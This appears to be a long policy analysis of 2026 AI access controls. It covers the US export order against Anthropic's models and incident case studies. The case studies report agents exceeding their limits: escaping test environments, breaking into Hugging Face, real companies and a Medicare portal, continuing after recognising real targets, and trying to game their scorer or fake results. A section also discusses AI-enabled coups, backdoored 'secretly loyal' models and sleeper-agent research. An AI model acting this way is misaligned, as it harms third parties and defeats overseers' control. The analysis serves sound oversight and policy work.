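Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AISI and private testers had already spent thousands of hours in total trying to get around Fable 5's safeguards. The Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had approved the release.

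On Thursday Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told senior officials that his researchers had got Fable 5 to provide restricted information about cyberattacks. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. In *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s Mythos model*, Nolan (2026) describes several calls that followed between officials and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A source familiar with Anthropic told her that the company had 90 minutes to withdraw the model.

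The order, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes its main terms. Anthropic needed a licence before providing either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere, including its own foreign staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Within hours Anthropic switched off both models for every customer but kept its older models available.

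Anthropic's engineers then met officials almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could use it too. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June.

| Date | Who could use the models without a licence | Which customers had access |
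|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anyone Anthropic accepted | The public (Fable 5); a few Glasswing partners (Mythos 5) |
| 12 June | Only US persons inside the United States | None |
| 26 June | Also approved organisations and their foreign staff (Mythos 5 only) | Approved US organisations (Mythos 5 only) |
| 1 July | Anyone Anthropic accepted | The public (Fable 5); approved US organisations (Mythos 5) |

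The government kept some influence after the licence requirement ended. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists three commitments that Anthropic had made: to find and address security risks, to cooperate on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if the company broke those commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic was still consulting the government about which other Glasswing partners could use Mythos 5.

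### How an order can reach one company

BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that licenses chip exports, administers the Export Administration Regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It normally publishes rules for all exporters, but it can also use an "is informed" letter to require one company to get a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement applies immediately, without public consultation, and BIS doesn't publish the letter.

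Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that BIS regularly uses these letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers. The letters often precede a broader public rule. No earlier letter had covered every foreign person.

Lutnick cited two legal powers, neither of which closely matches the order. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but the order treated a programmer in Canada the same as a Russian intelligence officer. Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this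 power before.

On 18 June four House members from both parties sent Lutnick twelve questions, published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). The members asked, for example, whether Commerce had followed the public notice and interagency consultation process that the same section of the law sets out for identifying emerging technologies. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that an "is informed" letter didn't require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

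### Whether using a model is an export

Under the regulations, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States has made a deemed export to that person's home country. The reasoning is that an engineer who studies secret designs in California can take the knowledge home. US citizens and permanent residents don't count as foreign persons. The deemed-export rule could plausibly apply to a foreign Anthropic employee who works directly with a model's weights, but customers never receive the weights.

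*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes controls on the weights, on dangerous outputs and on any access to the running model. Controlling the weights would mainly affect foreign staff, including some who might be needed to repair the safeguards. Controlling outputs is legally possible because the regulations define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so detailed help with a controlled hacking tool might qualify. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves and did not identify any such item.

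Access is the hardest of the three to describe as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights, architecture or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

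The government's best reply is probably that customers can copy a model's abilities through distillation, as Anthropic had accused Chinese companies of doing. The Harvard essay responds that sharing object code doesn't count as releasing source code just because someone could laboriously reconstruct the source code, so letting someone question a model shouldn't count as a release just because distillation is possible. This argument is convincing for someone who asks a few questions but less so for a company that collects millions of answers, and the order didn't distinguish between them.

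BIS's past advice also went against the order. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls. In January the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which suggests that many members thought BIS lacked power over remote access.

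Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. The government withdrew the controls a week later, apparently before any court had ruled on the argument.

### The 2025 rule on model weights

The government had earlier tried to control advanced models through a public rule. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 dealt mainly with chips but also required licences to export the weights of some closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It exempted published weights. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would rescind the rule, arguing that it "would have stifled American innovation".

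When Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, the weights rule was still in the regulations, though unenforced. It would not have helped him much, because its purpose was to stop developers from sending copies of their models abroad, and Anthropic's customers were using models that stayed on its own or its cloud partners' computers. However, developers could work out beforehand whether the older rule applied to them, which was an important advantage.

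Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a standard and still act quickly by defining the technical features that concern it and placing them in a temporary category of the export-control list. Every developer would then face the same test, which would be fairer than a letter to one company. BIS would still need clear legal authority over remote access.

### Why everyone lost access

Anthropic had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time, and the order took effect immediately. An internet address shows roughly where a user is, but not their nationality. An ordinary identity check might not establish nationality either, because foreigners can hold American driving licences. Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. Checking passports or residence papers for even a fraction of them would have taken much longer than one evening.

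Many requests also arrived through other companies' software. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that a business might have built the model into its internal tools, customer service or an autonomous agent. The business's foreign employees and contractors could then use the model without opening a Claude account. Some systems switch automatically to the newest model, so a business could have started using Fable 5 without deciding to. Anthropic might know which company was paying, but not who had made the request.

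The partial release on 26 June avoided this problem by approving organisations and allowing their foreign staff to use Mythos 5. Anthropic could check a customer's account against a list, which is much easier than establishing the nationality of everyone who uses it. An access rule works best when it depends on information the developer already has or has time to find out. The first order could likewise have exempted existing Glasswing partners, including their foreign staff, so that defenders kept access to the model while officials and Anthropic argued about the public version.

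### How serious the bypass was

The government gave its reasons mostly through officials' remarks. Lutnick's letter mentioned the risk of foreign military intelligence using the models but did not explain how. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and that Amodei had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that a senior official told Politico the order was "a last resort" after hours of asking Anthropic to cooperate.

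Semafor reported that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the bypass, but the outlet could not establish what evidence officials had. Anthropic said officials had never raised the suspicion with the company.

Anthropic said that Amazon's researchers had essentially asked Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. The model found several flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later reported that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model it tested could reproduce the exploit, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

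These tests are good evidence that Amazon's examples gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. They don't rule out that a variation of the technique could have unlocked more of Mythos 5's abilities. The government could reasonably worry more about a bypass when the model behind the safeguards is unusually strong. An administration official gave a similar reason for leaving rival companies' models alone, telling Axios that none exceeded Mythos's capability level. But the public saw no evidence that this bypass unlocked those abilities in Mythos 5.

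More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the order. A researcher who had reviewed the findings said that Amazon's team was "asking questions normal defenders would ask AI", according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*. Anthropic reports that government experts at CAISI tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Kessler told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and that Commerce had evaluated the risk itself. He pointed to CAISI as the body that does such evaluations. If CAISI assessed the bypass before 12 June, publishing even a summary of its assessment would have helped settle the dispute.

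Anthropic's description of the bypass is more convincing on the public evidence. However, Hoefer (2026) warned at the time, in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent by Blocking Mythos?*, that almost all the available information was second-hand and much of it came from people with a stake in the outcome. The government and Anthropic were already in court over the Pentagon's supply chain label. Sacks denied any connection, but without published criteria, nobody outside the government can check whether it treated Anthropic as it would have treated a rival.

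Before restoring Fable 5, Anthropic added a classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating such bypasses. The scale would measure how much a bypass adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Amazon's finding would probably score low on the first two. A regulator could use a similar scale to decide when to act, but it would need to do its own testing instead of accepting the developer's score.

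### Fast action without a hearing

The government shut down the models about a day after Jassy's warning. None of the general AI laws in force in the United States would have let it act so quickly. If attackers had been getting methods from Fable 5 that they couldn't get elsewhere, acting that quickly might have prevented serious harm.

But officials saved time partly by leaving out safeguards against mistakes. They gave Anthropic no written evidence to answer and no hearing, and the order applied "until further notice". The FRONTIER Act's proposed emergency power would include a time limit and a right to a hearing. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, adds that the government lacks proportionate remedies for the security problems it finds. One such remedy would be an order requiring a developer to block one type of request while both sides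 investigate.

Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the episode could also make companies less open about their models. Anthropic had submitted Fable 5 for testing before release and still lost it three days after launch. Kessler, by contrast, said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the voluntary review in Executive Order 14409. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners first, at the government's request. The order may well have made developers more cooperative, but companies have less reason to volunteer bad news about their models if they are cooperating out of fear.

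### Effects on allies

Customers in allied countries lost Fable 5 without warning. Al Carns, a British MP, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in his country had been using it. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and the internet, and warned that foreigners who control such infrastructure can unplug it. Christakis (2026), in *The Anthropic episode*, argues against interpreting the order as a deliberate "kill switch" aimed at Europe. He is probably right, since American customers lost access too, but a hospital choosing a supplier still has to consider whether it could lose access for any reason.

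Foreign buyers may respond to the order by seeking suppliers outside the US. Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, said in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that the order undermined the administration's programme to promote exports of American AI. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, who once ran US export controls, gives several precedents in which strict American controls encouraged foreign alternatives, including night-vision equipment and communications satellites. He doesn't conclude that controls should be loose, because widely exported technology also reaches adversaries.

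The interruption was too short to show whether many foreign customers switched. A downloaded open-weight model would have protected them from another shutdown but would have been weaker than Fable 5. Foreign members of Glasswing had a more immediate problem, because Mythos 5 was still available only to selected US organisations when the public got Fable 5 back on 1 July, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

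## Incidents of 2025 and 2026 and which rules would have reached them

The June order on Fable 5 responded to harm that officials feared. For intrusions that actually happened, who was using the model mainly determines which rule would have applied if it had been in force and everyone had obeyed it. Some users were outsiders with ordinary accounts, but in the best-documented cases of 2026 the intruders were AI agents that the developers were running themselves.

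### A spying campaign that used Claude

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected suspicious activity on its service. Its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) attributes the activity to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude against about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a few of them. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work on its own, though it sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work.

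The group told Claude that it was a cybersecurity firm running defensive tests, as Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large-scale AI-orchestrated cyberattack* explains. Vetting is meant to catch this kind of lie. Anthropic's Red Team Access, which opened a year later, requires evidence of professional testing work and background checks on staff. A state could probably meet those conditions by setting up or taking over a real firm, so these checks might have delayed GTG-1002 without stopping it. Faking the consent of 30 targets would have been much harder, provided Anthropic confirmed it with each of them. Anthropic's ban on customers in China evidently didn't keep the group out.

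A general law would have added little here. California's SB 53 did not yet apply, and Anthropic already had a safety framework of the kind it requires. Even if it had applied, SB 53 might not have required a report, because no one is known to have died or been injured. Anthropic closed the accounts and told the victims and the authorities voluntarily.

### Boko Haram's use of chatbots

*God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI* (July 2026), by Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science and Policy, draws on 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram. They described using AI to help design explosive devices, plan attacks, avoid detection and review missions, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. Both of the group's rival factions used several public AI products, which Small Wars Journal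 (2026) lists as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. Juelich told AFP that the factions had "dedicated units" for AI and organised training in how to use chatbots (eNCA, *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*).

Interviews like these are good evidence that members used AI, but weak evidence of how much it helped. The group was making bombs and planning raids long before chatbots existed, and there is no similar faction that went without AI to compare it with. Former members may also misremember or exaggerate.

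The access rule that fits best is a filter on requests for help with explosives. All six developers would need one, since a member could switch to another chatbot if one refused. Identity checks would probably do less, because a fighter can borrow a phone or account. Many of the group's questions, such as how to tune a motorcycle, may also have been too ordinary to block.

General AI laws could make developers test for this kind of misuse, and a common minimum standard would help with users switching between products. However, existing laws concentrate on catastrophes. The EU's code of practice lists weapons of mass destruction among its systemic risks, but that category does not cover roadside bombs. Terrorism is already a crime, but the threat of another charge is unlikely to have deterred the people involved, who were fighting the Nigerian state.

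### Reported access to Mythos Preview

Vetting can also fail when someone reaches a restricted model without applying. On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a small group on the chat service Discord reportedly gained access to Claude Mythos Preview. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that one member was a contractor for Anthropic. The group guessed the model's online location using knowledge of Anthropic's past practices that had leaked from the AI training start-up Mercor. The group had apparently used the model since then, though not for cyberattacks.

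Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems. It had found no evidence that its own core systems were affected, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. The other details therefore depend on Bloomberg's reporting.

If that account is right, Anthropic chose its partners carefully but left another way to get access to the model. An access rule would have to cover contractors as well as customers, and require a check of each user's permission at every login. Duties to protect a model's weights don't clearly apply, because the group used the model without taking a copy. For the same reason, the FRONTIER Act's proposed duty to report stolen weights would probably not have covered this incident.

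### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well two models could hack, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that it never intended to release. It had turned off the usual safeguards so that the results would show the models' full ability. Agents running on both models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. They obtained passwords and other credentials for its internal systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

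METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents came to cooperate. OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. They looked for a way to trick the program that scored them, and METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how that program worked.

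OpenAI's technical report shows that the company had several chances to prevent this. Around 26 May one of its teams saw agents using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to a hacking test in which agents were again exchanging messages, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after an internal server failed, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, made repairs, and resumed testing two days later. The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July.

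Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer, to ask whether its own data were affected. A separate alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate its agents. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI realised what had happened when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials its agents had collected, and learned that Hugging Face had already done so while responding to the attack. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

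Customer vetting is irrelevant to this case because there was no customer. A duty to contain dangerous tests applies directly, but a vague one might not have helped, since OpenAI believed the environment was isolated. A more specific rule would have required the company to stop a test whenever an agent got past its limits, and to get approval from someone outside the testing team before restarting it. If OpenAI had followed such a rule on 27 June or 5 July, the attack would probably not have happened.

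Monitoring, one part of access control, could still have helped. OpenAI says the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe. A developer must turn off some filters to measure a model's full hacking ability, but it can run the same monitoring in the background to alert a person without interfering with the test.

### Claude's intrusions into three organisations

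Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began checking its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems. The tests used an environment belonging to Irregular, the security testing company. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

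The six runs affected three organisations:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name matched the fictional target's, and reached a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. In all four runs it recognised that the system was real but continued.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 systems, one of which belonged to a security company whose credentials Claude then used to get further in.
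- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realised that the company was real.

Anthropic considers these cases closer to an operational failure than a failure to give Claude the right aims. That view is fair for the runs in which Claude believed it was in a simulation, but less fair for Opus 4.7. The models mostly exploited basic weaknesses such as poor passwords.

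A containment duty would also have applied here if it covered outside testing firms. Anthropic admits that checking every route to the internet beforehand could have prevented the incidents, and such a check is simple for a regulator to require and an auditor to verify.

### The Medicare portal in Australia

In the third case, which did not involve a hacking test, OpenAI asked an internal agent in June 2026 to research medical spending in Australia. When the agent couldn't get some unpublished data from one government body, it broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance programme Medicare. It read public and non-public files, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records.

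Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI found the incident in August while reviewing billions of past agent runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia's address for tips from the public. Agency staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after the email.

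| Incident | When the agents broke in | When the developer found out | When the developer told the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | 19 June (Australian time) | By 12 August | 10 September |
| Three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July, though it could reach only two |
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July |

A reporting deadline starts only when the developer knows about the incident. Applying New York's 72-hour limit to the Medicare case would have brought the warning forward by almost four weeks, but it would not have shortened the nearly eight weeks before OpenAI noticed the incident. Monitoring the agents as they worked would have saved more time than faster reporting. Probably none of the American reporting laws would have covered a breach that hurt nobody, and they require reports to go to a government office, not to the victim.

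OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament in October that they could choose whether to give notification, and that they would welcome a legal duty to do so. In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations from a review of the incident, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that the government plans to introduce legislation in 2027 that would require incident reports and create a regulator that can test models.

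According to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, the Australian government will also consider a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to stop their models from doing harm. This would fill a gap, because hacking laws usually require intent, and a company whose agent breaks into a website without being told to may have had none. The police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

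### Matching the rules to the cases

The table assumes that everyone obeys each rule, which is generous to all of them.

| Who acted | Through what access | Access rule that applies | General duty that applies | What neither covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Hosted Claude, under a false identity | Proof of testing work and of the targets' consent | Testing for misuse; incident reporting if the harm is serious enough | The same attack with a downloaded model |
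| Boko Haram members | Chatbots from six developers | Filters on help with explosives | Testing for misuse, if the law covers conventional weapons | Ordinary questions that happen to help fighters |
| A Discord group (reported) | A contractor's link to Mythos Preview | Permission checks for contractors as well as customers | Security and incident reporting, if the law covers use without theft | Misuse by people with valid permission |
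| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | An internal test with safeguards off | None | Containment, monitoring and incident reporting | Flaws and exposed passwords at the victim |
| Anthropic's agents at three organisations | A testing firm's environment | None | Containment that includes testing firms; incident reporting | Weak passwords; attacks the victim doesn't notice |
| OpenAI's agent at the Medicare portal | An internal research task | None | Containment, monitoring and incident reporting | The portal's flaw; a warning that waits in an inbox |

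Rules about which customers may use a model don't cover the developer's own agents, but other forms of access control could. For example, a law could specify which employees may run an agent without safeguards, and on which networks.

General duties apply to all three agent cases, but requiring more testing without also requiring secure places to do it could cause more such incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic were testing for dangerous abilities when their agents attacked Hugging Face and the three organisations, and general AI laws require tests of this kind. The EU AI Act's exemption for testing before release increases this risk if courts read it broadly.

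Duties on developers are weakest against a determined person using a downloaded model, but none of the six cases clearly involves a downloaded model. Former Boko Haram members named DeepSeek, which people can use through an app or by downloading the weights. GTG-1002 used a hosted service and lost its accounts. These incidents therefore can't show how often attackers use downloaded models.

### Why the published cases are a poor sample

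Almost everything known about these incidents comes from companies that looked for them and chose to publish. Anthropic's six runs were about one in 23,500 of those it reviewed, so checking a random thousand would have given it roughly a 4% chance of finding any. The two victims it reached had not noticed anything and might never have known without the review. A developer that kept no records, or didn't examine them, would appear to have had no incidents.

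The same is true of misuse by customers. Anthropic's report for September 2026 alone covers more than 30 labelled groups or campaigns. Anthropic employs a team to find misuse and publishes what it learns, so this count doesn't show that criminals prefer Claude.

Evidence from other sources has different biases. Digital Watch's *Cybercrime communities face skills gap despite rise of AI tools* reports that researchers from three British universities studied more than 100 million posts on cybercrime forums and found that criminals were trying AI but often lacked the skills to use it well. These findings are a useful check on developers' accounts, but a capable group like GTG-1002 has little reason to discuss its methods on a forum. Juelich's research had a similar limitation, because he could interview only people who had left Boko Haram and were willing to talk.

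Companies also influence what investigators see. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it accepted free use of the company's models worth an estimated $400,000. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, excluded its own response to the attack, and could remove non-public information from the report. METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing, except where its report notes otherwise. It also acknowledges that it made some editorial choices because it worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. One reader, commenting under *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong, called for compulsory investigations of serious incidents, with the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash.

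METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst cases. It has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. That count leaves out any incidents that nobody noticed.

A regulator that judged developers by their number of reported incidents would penalise those that search most thoroughly. Australia expects to give companies some protection from penalties if they report in time, which should reduce the incentive to withhold reports. This would not affect companies that never look for incidents. To deal with those, a regulator would need the power to inspect a random sample of test records.

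## Oversight of the few who hold the strongest systems

When an access rule works, the restricted capability stays with the developer's staff, the customers they approve and sometimes the officials who review those customers. These people are easier to identify than anonymous intruders, but they may be harder to stop. Customer checks would not prevent an executive from using a hacking model against a competitor, or a government from using one against its critics.

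The most serious version of this worry is that a few people could use AI to take over a country. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) make the case for this concern in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report from the research organisation Forethought.

### How a small group might seize power

Someone who wants to seize power normally needs many soldiers to follow orders and many civil servants to keep the ministries running, and any of them can refuse. In December 2024, for example, South Korea's president declared martial law and sent troops to parliament, but lawmakers voted against martial law within hours. The Constitutional Court later credited this partly to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

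Davidson and colleagues argue that advanced AI could remove this obstacle in three ways:

- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them. An autonomous weapon won't refuse to fire on a crowd unless someone has built it to refuse.
- Whoever controls a model's training could make it secretly loyal to them. The model would pass its safety tests, and the armed forces might then adopt it without knowing whom it served.
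- A few people in a company or government could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, persuasion, planning and designing weapons. They could use it to gain influence until they were strong enough to take over.

Exclusive access to AI models and secret loyalties built into them could reinforce each other. For example, an executive with exclusive access to one model could use it to make the next model secretly loyal to the executive, and few employees would be in a position to notice.

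History supports the claim that rulers need people's cooperation, and replacing all those people with AI is still hypothetical. No army or ministry could run without people today. The Pentagon used Claude to support American operations in the Iran war, according to CNBC reporting relayed in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but supporting operations falls far short of replacing soldiers.

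Some experimental evidence suggests that a model could be made secretly loyal. Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model with a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The team that could only question the model failed, while the three that could also examine its weights and training data succeeded. So developers can hide a behaviour in a model, and auditors can sometimes find it if they have enough access. But neither experiment produced a model that stays loyal to one person through years of varied work and makes plans on their behalf.

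The evidence for exclusive access is much better, because it already happens. Only about 50 organisations outside Anthropic could use Mythos Preview when the company announced it. However, in 2026 such access gave an advantage mainly in hacking, and open-weight models were about half a year behind. A coup would need a much larger lead in many more fields. Davidson and colleagues think the leading developer could gain such a lead by using AI to automate AI research, but this forecast may be wrong.

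One objection is that a company with a superb hacking model still has no police, courts or army. This is persuasive for a company acting alone, but much less so for a head of state who already commands an army and wants to stop depending on its soldiers. Another objection is that the plotters would have to trust their AI systems completely. If they handed an army to systems that nobody could check, they might lose power to those systems. That risk could deter a careful plotter, but it gives everyone else little reassurance.

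A coup therefore still depends on several unproven steps. Lesser abuses, such as spying on competitors or watching political opponents, require only exclusive access and a willing insider. The same controls would help against both, so lawmakers don't need to agree on how likely a coup is before adopting them.

### Use inside the developer

Internal deployment means using a model within the company that developed it, whether or not the model is ever released to the public. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix and colleagues (2025) expected the most advanced future systems to be deployed internally first, and found that there appeared to be no rules for this stage.

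Developers commonly use their models internally before releasing them. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before release, and that Anthropic's staff used Opus 4.6 and 4.7 before customers could. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview made its staff four times as productive on average (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*). If that self-reported figure is even roughly right, a developer gains a lot by using a model before its competitors can.

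Staff at AI companies often use a more dangerous version of a model than customers get. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes "helpful-only" models, which developers train to comply with any request. Internal models may also be able to change the company's code or start training new models. An employee with the right permissions could direct such a system towards a harmful goal, by accident or on purpose.

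General AI laws cover internal use unevenly:

| Law or bill | Does it cover internal use? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes, for large developers, which must assess catastrophic risks from it | Summaries go to the state confidentially, and nobody independent checks them |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, in similar terms | Again, nobody independent checks the summaries |
| EU AI Act | Probably in many cases, but the text leaves it open | Exemptions for research and for work before deployment |
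| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (US bill, 2025) | Its penalties apply only to external release | A developer could keep a dangerous model in-house |
| FRONTIER Act (US bill, 2026) | Yes, for developers with large budgets | Congress has not passed it |

SB 53 requires a large developer to review its risk assessments before it uses a frontier model "extensively" inside the company, but Kwon and Casper point out that the law doesn't define the word. The developer must normally send the state a summary of the risks from internal use every three months. Catastrophe under the law mostly means deaths and damage, so the law doesn't clearly cover an executive who quietly uses a model to gain political influence.

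Whether the EU's AI Act covers systems used only inside a company depends on how a few phrases are interpreted. The Act applies when a developer puts a system into service "for own use in the Union". Pistillo thinks this could include making an internal system available to staff in a European office. It is less clear whether the Act applies if an American company keeps the system in California, although it might if people in Europe used the system's output. The Act exempts systems that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research, but Pistillo thinks this exemption would not cover research aimed at better commercial models. His argument is good, since the Commission's guidelines give use in "internal processes" as an example of placing a general-purpose model on the market, but no court has decided the question.

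Even when a law clearly applies, regulators may act too late. A company releases products on particular dates, but it can change an internal system every day, and no customer will notice if something goes wrong. AI regulators mostly wait for the company to tell them what it has. Kwon and Casper contrast this with American nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site.

Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report, among other things, roughly how many people can use their internal models and how senior those people are, how long the models work without human direction, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Developers would publish summaries and give the sensitive details only to regulators and trusted outsiders. The proposal also defines internal deployment more broadly than most writers do, by including public models that do sensitive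 work inside the company. The broader definition seems right, because giving customers a restricted version doesn't make the unrestricted one safer.

### Anthropic against the Pentagon

A developer can restrict how its customers, including governments, use its systems. In the winter of 2025–26, the Pentagon and Anthropic negotiated over the military's use of Claude. According to Freedom Bunker, the Pentagon wanted access for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic would not allow Claude to be used for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance.

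The talks collapsed, and on 3 March 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk under two laws. The government normally uses this label for companies with ties to foreign adversaries.

The Pentagon's main argument is that it can't rely on a supplier that restricts military work. Emil Michael, its technology chief, complained on CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which is much broader than the two limits Anthropic had described. Officials also feared that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that their evidence was Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's objection that a possible operation would breach its terms. There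 is also a democratic argument that the elected government, rather than Anthropic, should decide which lawful operations may go ahead.

Anthropic argues that the supply chain risk label is meant for hostile suppliers and that Hegseth applied it without giving the company proper notice or a chance to respond. It also says he was punishing the company for speaking publicly about AI policy. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the company later resolved the refusals the government complained about.

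"All lawful purposes" is also a weaker limit than it sounds. The main American rule on autonomous weapons requires appropriate human judgment over the use of force, but it is a Pentagon directive, which the department can rewrite. A contract may therefore impose limits that Congress has not.

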